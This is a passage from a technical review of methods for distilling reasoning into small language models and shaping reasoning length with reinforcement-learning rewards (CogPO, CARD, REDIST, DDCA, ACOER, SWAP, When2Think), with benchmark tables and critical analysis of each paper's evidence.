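Rewriting may still be useful despite these results. If sorting alone would discard the unsuitable traces, rewriting them recovers some of their problems for training, which could matter more when a developer has few suitable traces. Rewriting also supplies the pairs for the next stage of training.

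### Three kinds of preference pair

After CRV, Cai and colleagues had up to three versions of a trace for the same problem: a suitable one, a correct but unsuitable one, and an incorrect one from a failed rewrite. Their algorithm, cognitive preference optimisation (CogPO), trains on pairs of these using the DPO loss, with a different β for each kind of pair.

| Chosen | Rejected | β |
|---|---|---|
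| Correct and suitable | Correct but unsuitable | 0.1 |
| Correct but unsuitable | Incorrect | 0.2 |
| Correct and suitable | Incorrect | 0.5 |

For example, one problem asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The suitable trace uses the right angle to calculate ½ × 3 × 4 = 6. The unsuitable one gets 6 from the determinant of two vectors. The incorrect one takes half the sum of the sides, ½ × (3 + 4 + 5), which also equals 6. All three would earn the same outcome reward, but CogPO can teach the student to prefer the valid methods.

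The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where the gap $m$ is how much more the chosen trace's log probability has risen than the rejected trace's. The table shows how the loss depends on β.

| Gap m | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

A larger β makes the loss steeper near m = 0, where m is the gap between the two traces. The student therefore gets a stronger push to separate them at first, but the push fades sooner as the gap grows. Its strength is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start, when m = 0, this is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. At m = 5, it is about 0.04 for both.

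The initial pushes for the triangle traces add up to +0.30 for the suitable one, +0.05 for the unsuitable one and −0.35 for the incorrect one. With β = 0.1 for every pair, the totals would be +0.10, 0 and −0.10. CogPO therefore starts by pushing much harder against the incorrect trace than a uniform β of 0.1 would, and it pushes slightly toward the unsuitable trace because that trace is correct.

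The effect changes later in training. The gaps add up, so if the gap is 10 between the suitable and unsuitable traces and 5 between the unsuitable and incorrect ones, it is 15 between the suitable and incorrect ones. The loss for this last pair, which has β = 0.5, is then almost zero, while the other two pairs each still have a loss of 0.31. The largest β therefore prioritizes correctness early in training but doesn't require the widest final gap.

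### CogPO against other preference methods

Cai and colleagues compared CogPO with ordinary DPO (β fixed at 0.1) and with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. All three started from the student trained on CRV's data and used the same pairs.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | CogPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
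| GSM8K | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.4 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| MMLU | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 46.6 |
| Average | 56.8 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 58.3 |

Together, CRV and CogPO raised the AIME score from 20.0 with plain SFT to 30.0, or three more problems out of 30. In the abstract of the conference version, *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that the combination beats other methods "by a large margin". That is a fair description of the 3.9-point lead over plain SFT, but CogPO leads SimPO by only 0.7 points, including one problem on AIME and one on MATH-500.

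CogPO's advantage over DPO could come from larger values of β or from matching β to the kind of pair. Cai and colleagues tried several settings on four benchmarks and report that the matched values did best, which supports their design. They didn't try CogPO on the student trained with sorting alone, which had the higher average before preference training.

The full method gained more with a larger dataset. On OpenThoughts-114k, it beat plain SFT by an average of 6.1 points over AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. With weaker traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, plain SFT lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score from 30.7 to 20.9, and the full method brought it back only to 23.9.

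The gains were also smaller for a 3-billion-parameter student than for a 14-billion-parameter one, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a capacity gap that remains after rewriting. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to make reasoning accessible to small models.

### Preferring less verbose traces

DPO can also target verbosity directly. In their OmniThought experiment, Cai and colleagues reused the 10,000 problems on which they had compared selection strategies. For each problem, the preferred trace had an RV of 3 to 5 and the rejected trace had the highest RV. Training started from the student already trained on traces selected by both RV and CD.

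| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 12,248 | 10,352 |
| MATH-500 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 3,676 | 3,108 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 42.9 | 6,295 | 5,635 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.6 | 39.9 | 8,599 | 7,658 |

Outputs became 10% to 15% shorter on all four benchmarks, while scores rose on three and stayed the same on AIME. The reduction in length is more certain than the gains in accuracy, because it occurred on every benchmark and the preference pairs directly reward it. The accuracy gains amount to 9 more problems solved on MATH-500, 4 on GPQA-Diamond and about 17 on LiveCodeBench.

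AIME has the longest outputs but didn't gain the most, which is evidence against the higher scores coming from fewer answers hitting the token limit. The most verbose traces may also contain more abandoned attempts, and rejecting those traces may discourage such attempts. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a benefit of brevity itself. It also doesn't show that an RV of 3 to 5 is the right target, since Cai and colleagues didn't try choosing the shortest trace.

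Very small changes per token can lower this loss a lot, because DPO sums log probabilities over the whole trace. Lowering the log probability of each token in a 10,000-token rejected trace by 0.001 widens the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected traces by 10. With β = 0.1, that cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

### Removing the teacher's abandoned attempts

In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning makes a teacher good at solving problems but doesn't guarantee that a smaller model can learn from its reasoning. Their method, Cognition-Aligned Reasoning Distillation (CARD), trains a model to rewrite the teacher's "solver trajectories" as "teaching trajectories".

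CARD rewrites only traces that contain abandoned attempts, which a model judge identifies using Feng and colleagues' Failed-Step Fraction. In the main experiment, 8,819 of 30,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics problems contained such attempts. The rewriting model, the Reformatter, has 7 or 8 billion parameters and was trained with GRPO on 5,000 other problems. It changes the reasoning but not the teacher's final answer.

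The reward for a rewrite is

$$R = v\,c\,\big(\lambda_1 s_{\text{trace}}+\lambda_2 s_{\text{answer}}\big)$$

Here c is 1 if the rewrite has no abandoned attempts, and v is 1 if it doesn't mention that it is a rewrite. Each is otherwise 0, and if either is 0, so is the whole reward. The score $s_{\text{trace}}$ is high when the student's predictions for the rewritten trace, made without seeing the original, are close to the Reformatter's. The score $s_{\text{answer}}$ is high when the student's predictions for the answer text are similar whether it is given the rewritten trace or the original. Both scores are relative to other rewrites of the same trace.

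The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and over two general ones: ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU-Pro without its mathematics questions.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Llama-3.2-1B, maths | Llama-3.2-1B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.7 | 70.0 | 23.6 | 54.6 | 10.4 | 28.5 |
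| Original traces | 51.8 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 54.5 | 11.4 | 27.5 |
| Selected by answer consistency (MCC-KD) | 50.6 | 56.7 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 12.6 | 25.6 |
| Selected by student perplexity (MoRSD) | 50.7 | 57.1 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| Unimportant tokens deleted (TokenSkip) | 48.7 | 57.8 | 29.4 | 54.8 | 12.2 | 24.8 |
| Replaced with a small model's traces | 51.5 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 51.8 | 11.8 | 30.0 |
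| CARD | 54.2 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 55.8 | 13.8 | 31.0 |

The mathematics gains of about 2.4 points over the original traces are modest but well supported. Luo and colleagues averaged scores over 8 or 16 answers per question and repeated the Qwen student's training with three random seeds. CARD scored higher with every seed, by an average of 2.6 points.

They also separated the effect of rewriting from that of filtering. For the Qwen student, replacing the traces that contained abandoned attempts with other DeepSeek-R1 traces that had none raised the mathematics average to 52.7. Avoiding abandoned attempts accounts for 0.9 of the 2.4 points, and rewriting for the other 1.5. This is better evidence for rewriting than CRV's comparison with sorting.

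Most of CARD's 14.7-point gain on the general benchmarks seems to come from training on text close to what the student would write itself. Training the Qwen student on the original traces badly damaged its general abilities, and CARD prevented this. But replacing the same traces with ones from the untrained Reformatter, which is apparently the same model as the student, worked almost as well. CARD's distinctive advantage is that it also improves mathematics.

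Rewriting more traces didn't help. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the traces, the Qwen student's mathematics average never exceeded 51.4, slightly below its score with the original traces. The method is also sensitive to the judge. Reversing 5% of the judge's decisions about abandoned attempts lowered the average from 54.2 to 52.9, erasing over half of the gain.

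### Starting from the student's own attempts

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced REDIST in the same month as CARD. REDIST begins with the student's trace, whereas CRV and CARD begin with a teacher's. The student answers questions from supplied passages and has to connect facts from several of them while ignoring irrelevant ones.

For each question, the student writes four drafts, and REDIST picks the most promising one, preferring drafts with the right answer. A larger model then writes four edited versions of that draft. If the draft was correct, the larger model revises it against the passages without being told the answer separately. If the draft was wrong, the larger model also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.

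A frozen copy of the student then answers the question using the passages and each version in turn. REDIST keeps the version that makes the correct answer most probable, as long as the student also produces that answer. This replaces the CRV Verifier's estimate with a test on the student itself. The test is still imperfect because the student might find the answer in the passages without using the trace.

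The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly after training on MuSiQue, one such question collection. The other three benchmarks test whether the training carries over to different questions. All methods began with the same 4,000 training questions but kept different numbers of them.

| Training data | Questions kept | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
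| None | – | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 4,000 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Student's correct traces | 1,466 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| STaR | 3,671 | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Teacher traces chosen by surprisal | 2,477 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Teacher traces chosen by Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 2,477 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| Teacher traces chosen by LARK | 2,477 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
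| MBT-R | 3,995 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| REDIST | 3,691 | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

STaR has the student explain the correct answers to questions it got wrong. MBT-R, REDIST's closest competitor, also has a larger model rewrite the student's drafts, but into a fixed sequence of stages. REDIST beats MBT-R by half a point on MuSiQue and 5.3 points on 2Wiki. Training on answers alone nearly matched REDIST on MuSiQue but made the student worse than the untrained model on the other three benchmarks, so testing only on MuSiQue would have missed most of the value of the traces.

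Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| Best student draft, without editing | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Editing model can't see the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| No repair of wrong drafts | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| No extra training weight on the answer | 59.2 | 65.2 | 63.0 |

Hiding the student's draft from the editing model lowered the student's 2Wiki score by 20 points, leaving it below the untrained score. This strongly supports building on what the student already does, at least on that benchmark. Edits to correct drafts changed only about 1% of the tokens, compared with 30% for repairs of incorrect drafts.

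REDIST's 2Wiki lead over MBT-R is less secure. Removing the extra weight on the answer, which is a change to the loss and unrelated to rewriting, eliminates 3.4 of the 5.3 points. The choice of editing model matters as much. With Gemma4-26B-A4B in place of Qwen3-14B, REDIST scored 62.4 on 2Wiki, slightly below MBT-R, even though the Gemma model repaired a slightly higher share of the wrong drafts. However, REDIST led on MuSiQue for all four students in the study and on 2Wiki for three.

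### Explaining backwards from a known answer

Showing the rewriting model the answer carries a risk, and Li and colleagues cite a controlled test of it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one after also seeing the answer, which its reasoning had to reach. They kept only problems for which both traces ended correctly, then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the two sets of traces.

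The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. A correctness filter can't prevent this gap, because every trace in both sets had the right answer.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to justify the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the MATH-500 score recovered to 90.7%, and more neutral instructions brought it to about 94%. The harmful traces tended to state the answer early. Deleting the line where each of these traces first gave the answer, then retraining, raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

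Trace length was a misleading guide to student performance here. Seeing the answer made the model write shorter traces, but the student trained on them wrote longer outputs at test time and failed to finish more often. Shortening the traces written without seeing the answer to the same length did no harm, and the student trained on those scored 95.0%.

The damage appeared in mathematics and programming, which require a derivation, but not on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. That may be why answer-guided repair helped REDIST, whose student answers from supplied passages. CRV is at greater risk of this damage because its Rethinker sees the answer and works mainly on mathematics and code. The Rethinker edits an existing derivation, which should make it less likely to reason backwards from the answer, but Cai and colleagues didn't test a Rethinker that can't see the answer.

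## Putting verbosity and difficulty into the reinforcement learning reward

Verbosity and difficulty scores can also be included in the reinforcement learning reward, where they shape the model's own reasoning during training. The model can then learn to exploit these scores.

### OmniThought's reward

Cai and colleagues tried this with OmniThought's scores. Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on every attempt would be slow, so they trained smaller reward models to predict RV and CD. The total reward adds these predictions to the usual rewards for format and accuracy:

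$$R=R_{\text{fmt}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{RV}R_{RV}+\lambda_{CD}R_{CD}$$

The weights λ set how much verbosity and difficulty count. The reinforcement learning experiment is not in the main text of Cai and colleagues' May 2025 version, but it appears in the 2026 version and in a related paper, *Thinking with DistilQwen* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Thinking with DistilQwen* adds that both reward models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model trained with GRPO was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training used 10,000 mathematics problems. The two papers give the same MATH-500 scores but different AIME scores.

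| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, OmniThought paper | AIME 2024, DistilQwen paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy and format | 78.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| With RV | 79.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| With CD | 80.8 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| With both | 81.4 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

The model trained with both scores solved 13 more MATH-500 problems than the one trained with plain GRPO, and the model trained with RV alone solved one more. The AIME gain is three problems in one paper and two in the other, and neither paper explains the difference. These gains are small for tests of this size, and each is based on a single test result.

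The OmniThought paper also leaves unclear what the reward encourages. Cai and colleagues define the predicted scores, which range from 0 to 1, but never define the reward terms $R_{RV}$ and $R_{CD}$. Each reward is presumably the predicted score itself, which would encourage the model to make its reasoning as verbose and difficult as possible. That would contradict the paper's argument that verbosity and difficulty should suit the problem and the student.

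The DistilQwen paper supplies a definition that makes more sense. If f is the predicted score and the developer chooses a target interval from L to H, then

$$R_{RV}=-\big|f-\text{clip}(f,\,L,\,H)\big|$$

and likewise for CD. The term is zero inside the interval and becomes more negative with distance from it. Cai and colleagues don't give the intervals they used. The table compares the two readings for a hypothetical RV target of 3 to 5.

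| Predicted RV | Reward if it is the scaled score | Reward with the target interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −0.33 |

The identical MATH-500 scores suggest that both papers describe the same runs, which probably used the interval reward. But that reward applies one target interval to both "1 + 1 = ?" and an olympiad problem, so even this version doesn't match verbosity to the problem.

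The original reason for the CD score doesn't apply in reinforcement learning, because the student writes the traces itself and so can already produce them. A CD reward can still steer the student towards simpler or more advanced methods, but the case for using it is weaker than in distillation.

The starting model had no training on long reasoning traces, so its solutions were probably brief. A reward for moderate verbosity would then have lengthened them, and longer working often helps such a model with competition problems. Neither paper reports the trained models' output lengths or their RV and CD scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of suitable verbosity from the effect of writing more. A reward for token count alone would have been a useful comparison.

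In a footnote, Cai and colleagues attribute the low scores after reinforcement learning to its smaller training set, which had 10,000 examples compared with over 500,000 for SFT. But SFT on 10,000 selected OmniThought traces had given the same model higher scores on both benchmarks. The teacher's worked solutions seem a more likely reason for the gap.

### Common length penalties

Most researchers who want shorter reasoning put the token count in the reward instead of using a judge. Suppose a model answers one problem four times. Two answers are right, with 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, with 3,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table gives a simple version of each common rule, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the token count, and γ is 0.0001 per token.

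| Rule | Reward | Right, 2,000 | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 3,000 | Wrong, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cap of 4,000 | $c$ up to the cap, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed price per token | $c(1-\gamma\ell)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated target of 4,000 | $c-\gamma\lvert\ell-4000\rvert$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Comparison within the group | $c(1-0.5\,\sigma(z))$ | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
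| Price scaled by success rate | $c(1-\gamma p\ell)$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A hard length cap counts a correct answer as a failure if it runs over the cap, and gives no extra reward for shortening an answer that already fits. ThinkPrune, which appears in many comparisons, uses caps and tightens them in stages.

When the reward uses a stated target, the prompt specifies how long the reasoning should be, so a user can choose the length after training. In the example, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens earn the same reward because they miss the target by the same amount. L1 uses this kind of target in two versions: L1-Exact is trained to match the stated length, and L1-Max is trained to stay within it.

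The comparison within the group uses z, the number of standard deviations by which a right answer is longer than the average right answer to the same problem. Here z is −1 for the shorter answer and +1 for the longer one. Right answers to a problem that needs 6,000 tokens aren't penalised for that length, because they are all long.

The last rule multiplies the penalty by p, the share of attempts that succeed, which is 0.5 here. If the model solved the problem only one time in eight, the difference in reward between the two right answers would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05. The rule therefore penalizes long reasoning less on problems the model usually fails.

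### Diluted baselines and easy problems

A fixed penalty per token can reduce accuracy a lot. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, attribute this to two faults. One is that the penalty doesn't adjust for difficulty. It falls most heavily on the long correct answers that hard problems need, and it may be too small to remove padding from answers to easy ones.

The other is what they call dilution. Wrong answers earn zero whatever their length, which lowers the average that GRPO subtracts. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a right answer with $\ell_i$ tokens has an advantage of

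$$A_i=(1-p)-\gamma\big(\ell_i-p\bar{\ell}\big)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the right answers. In the example that average is 4,000, but half the answers are wrong, so the formula compares each right answer with 2,000. The right answers have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, whereas without a penalty both would have 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of this dilution, because the penalty shrinks the standard deviation too. The two advantages become 1.51 and 0.30, which average 0.90, compared to 1.00 without the penalty. Dilution is therefore more serious for algorithms that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

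Peng and colleagues' repair, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for correctness and length:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta\,p\,\big(s_i-\bar{s}_{-i}\big),\qquad s_i=\sigma(z_i)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the average of s over the other right answers, and wrong answers get no length term. The correctness term is the answer's score (0 or 1) minus the average score of the rest of the group, as in RLOO. With β = 1, the right answers in the example get 0.90 and 0.44, and the wrong ones get −0.67. If only 2 of 16 answers were right, with the same lengths, they would get 0.99 and 0.88, so length would make little difference.

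They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

| Training | R1-Distill, accuracy | R1-Distill, tokens | DeepScaleR, accuracy | DeepScaleR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 6,612 | 72.5 | 4,522 |
| RLOO, no length term | 68.1 | 6,061 | 72.5 | 4,182 |
| GRPO, fixed price | 64.6 | 4,747 | 68.3 | 2,981 |
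| ThinkPrune, cap of about 4,000 | 66.7 | 4,590 | 72.1 | 3,824 |
| DDCA | 68.5 | 4,908 | 72.2 | 3,095 |

DDCA used 19% to 26% fewer tokens than training without a length term and kept nearly all the accuracy. The cut of about 60% that Peng and colleagues report for easy benchmarks holds only for DeepScaleR on GSM8K. The R1-Distill model used 28% fewer tokens on that benchmark.

The detailed results suggest that the fixed length penalty was too high for easy problems, where Peng and colleagues expected it to be too low. It reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. DeepScaleR's outputs there shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell 9.7 points, from 86.9% to 77.2%, compared with a 3.6-point drop on AIME 2025. The R1-Distill model lost 5.1 points on GSM8K and gained 1.4 on AIME.

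One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On an easy problem every attempt is often right, so the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels γ. If half the answers in the group have 290 tokens and half have 310, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers when half the group is right. Even a length penalty much smaller than the reward for correctness therefore becomes the whole training signal on these problems. DDCA also standardises lengths, but β still limits how much they count. The fixed-penalty model was trained with GRPO and the DDCA model with RLOO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DDCA's better results comes from avoiding this effect.

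### Collapse

With some length penalties, accuracy holds for hundreds of steps while outputs shrink, and then falls sharply. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee and colleagues tried to find the cause by training Qwen3-1.7B with 11 different rewards and otherwise identical settings. One family of rewards was, leaving out a bonus for correct format,

$$r=c+0.3\,c\,f(\ell)-\beta(1-c)f(\ell),\qquad f(\ell)=1-\frac{\ell}{8192}$$

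The second term is a bonus for short correct answers, and β controls a length term for incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens during training. The model began at 88.8% accuracy with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
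| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

Every run with β above zero collapsed, even when β was thirty times smaller than the weight on correct answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause. They argue that when every answer in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes the answers, and the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge.

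That last step is mistaken, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9, and in the two-answer case they analyse the advantage is always exactly 1. But their argument does contain a plausible reason why a tiny β could do harm. β cancels in an all-wrong group, just as γ cancels in an all-right one, so a β of 0.01 produces the same advantages there as 0.10.

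The evidence that wrong answers caused the collapse is less convincing. In the formula as printed, the β term penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 loses 0.015. This should make wrong answers longer, but Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis that long ones lose more. Either their code differs from the formula or something else caused the collapse.

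Other runs suggest that the bonus for short right answers contributes to the collapse. Accuracy also collapsed, to 55.8%, under a reward that gave every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, and one of the two runs with β = 0 collapsed too. Groups in which every answer is right are also common. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 95% of the time produces an all-right group 44% of the time, while a problem that it solves 20% of the time produces an all-wrong group less than 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues treat the pressure to shorten right answers as a secondary cause that depends on chance, but it may be the main one. They found that training stayed stable with rewards based on a simple length threshold, which don't favour the shorter of two right answers on the same side of the threshold.

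Their fix, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers and adds two safeguards. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, so the bonus doesn't grow automatically as answers get shorter. It also raises the weight on brevity in steps of 2% while accuracy holds, and cuts it in steps of 5% when accuracy has dropped by at least two points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
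|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 5,553 | 2,134 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 78.4 | 74.6 | 8,404 | 3,986 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 | 78.1 | 7,958 | 3,509 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3 | 55.3 | 9,579 | 5,177 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 13,298 | 8,922 |

The drop in accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 amounts to about five problems, and on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 difficult problems, accuracy rose slightly. Compression greatly reduces the number of tokens, and its effect on accuracy is too small to measure with these tests.

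It is less clear whether ACOER prevents collapse. Its control loop can lower the weight on brevity, but that weight cancels in groups where every answer is correct, so the loop can't reduce the pressure where it may be strongest. A single stable run of ACOER is also weak evidence, because the simpler reward with β = 0 avoided collapse in one of two runs. Lee and colleagues tested only one small model and acknowledge that they couldn't run enough repeats to estimate how often collapse occurs.

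### Penalising steps instead of whole traces

Every penalty so far applies to a whole answer, so it penalizes each token of a necessary derivation as much as each token of a restated question. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to penalize only the padding. Their method, SWAP, divides a trace into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, it records the average log probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer. A chunk that raises this average above its previous best receives a reward equal to the increase.

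If the trace is longer than the median correct trace for the same problem, SWAP also calculates a penalty equal to the excess length divided by the median length. If the median is 4,000 tokens, a 6,000-token trace has a penalty of 0.5. SWAP then splits the penalty among the chunks in proportion to $e^{-g/\tau}$, where g is the change in log probability over the chunk and τ controls how uneven the shares are.

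The table shows a simplified trace with four chunks and τ = 1. Before any reasoning, the log probability is −4.

| Chunk | Log probability afterwards | Gain | Penalty | Chunk reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

SWAP standardises these rewards and uses them only when the final answer is right. Each token gets credit for its own chunk and all later ones, so a useless chunk just before an important one gets some of the important chunk's credit.

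Li and colleagues trained two R1-Distill models on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy and length over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. AdaptThink trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, and LASER-DE adjusts its length reward to the problem's difficulty.

| Method | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, tokens | 7B, accuracy | 7B, tokens |
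|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3 | 9,988 | 57.8 | 11,733 |
| ThinkPrune | 42.2 | 5,810 | – | – |
| L1-Exact | – | – | 53.7 | 4,855 |
| L1-Max | – | – | 54.3 | 4,897 |
| AdaptThink | 43.4 | 6,390 | 57.4 | 9,776 |
| LASER-DE | 44.5 | 6,535 | 58.5 | 7,199 |
| SWAP | 46.5 | 4,367 | 59.5 | 5,872 |

SWAP cut length by at least half and had the highest average accuracy at both model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the L1 models produced even shorter outputs but lost 3.5 to 4.1 points. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter SWAP model scored 30.9, slightly below the original model's 31.5.

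The next table separates the parts of the method, using the smaller model.

| Reward | Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Outcome | On the whole trace | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Steps | None | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Outcome and steps | None | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Outcome and steps | The same fixed charge for every step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
| Outcome and steps | Excess length, shared equally | 46.3 | 5,499 |
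| Outcome and steps | Excess length, shared by gain | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training on outcome and step rewards alone, without any penalty. Directing the penalty at low-gain chunks adds only 0.2 points over sharing it equally, but it saves another 21% of the tokens. The table has no row for an outcome reward without a penalty, so some of the 45.7 may come simply from more reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues did run that comparison on Qwen3-14B, where the benefit of SWAP was almost entirely a reduction in tokens. Plain GRPO averaged 77.4% with 6,975 tokens, and SWAP averaged 77.6% with 4,324.

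SWAP may penalize checks as if they were padding. When a solution is already right, verifying it may not raise the probability of the correct answer much, so the check receives a large share of the penalty. Li and colleagues tested how much such low-gain chunks matter by deleting late chunks from 570 correct traces and letting the model continue. Removing a high-gain chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random one by 5.5, and a low-gain one by 1.3 (confidence interval 0 to 3.0). The low-gain chunks were therefore largely dispensable in correct traces. The test excluded traces that ended in wrong answers, where checks have the most errors to catch.

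A moderate weight on the step rewards cut length with little loss of accuracy, but larger weights reduced accuracy, most of all on AIME. Splitting traces into single sentences instead of 350-token chunks lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 86.5% to 79.3%, probably because the value of one sentence is hard to measure.

### Setting the pressure for each problem

DDCA estimates difficulty from the current group of attempts. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, estimate it in advance. Once per epoch, a reference model attempts every training problem several times, and the method stores its success rate and average token count. The reward for an attempt is then

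$$r=c\,\big(1+\delta e^{-a\ell/\tau}\big)-a$$

where a is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate, τ is its average token count on that problem, and δ is the largest possible bonus. The model can also skip the reasoning, in which case a right answer gets the full bonus.

Cutting a right answer from the reference average length to half of it raises the bonus from 0.44δ to 0.67δ if the reference model solves the problem 90% of the time, but only from 0.91δ to 0.96δ if it solves the problem 10% of the time. The incentive to be brief is about five times as strong on the easy problem. When2Think also standardises rewards across different problems instead of across attempts at the same one, so it should not amplify small length differences between right answers the way GRPO's division does.

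Shim and colleagues use "efficiency tax" to mean the accuracy lost on hard problems when reasoning is shortened. Their comparison uses 1.5-billion-parameter models and pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts is right. GSM-Plus contains grade-school problems, and LC-R1 is a method meant to remove reasoning that continues after the solution is reached.

| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
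|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 79.4 | 590 | 46.0 | 14,195 | 32.0 | 12,616 |
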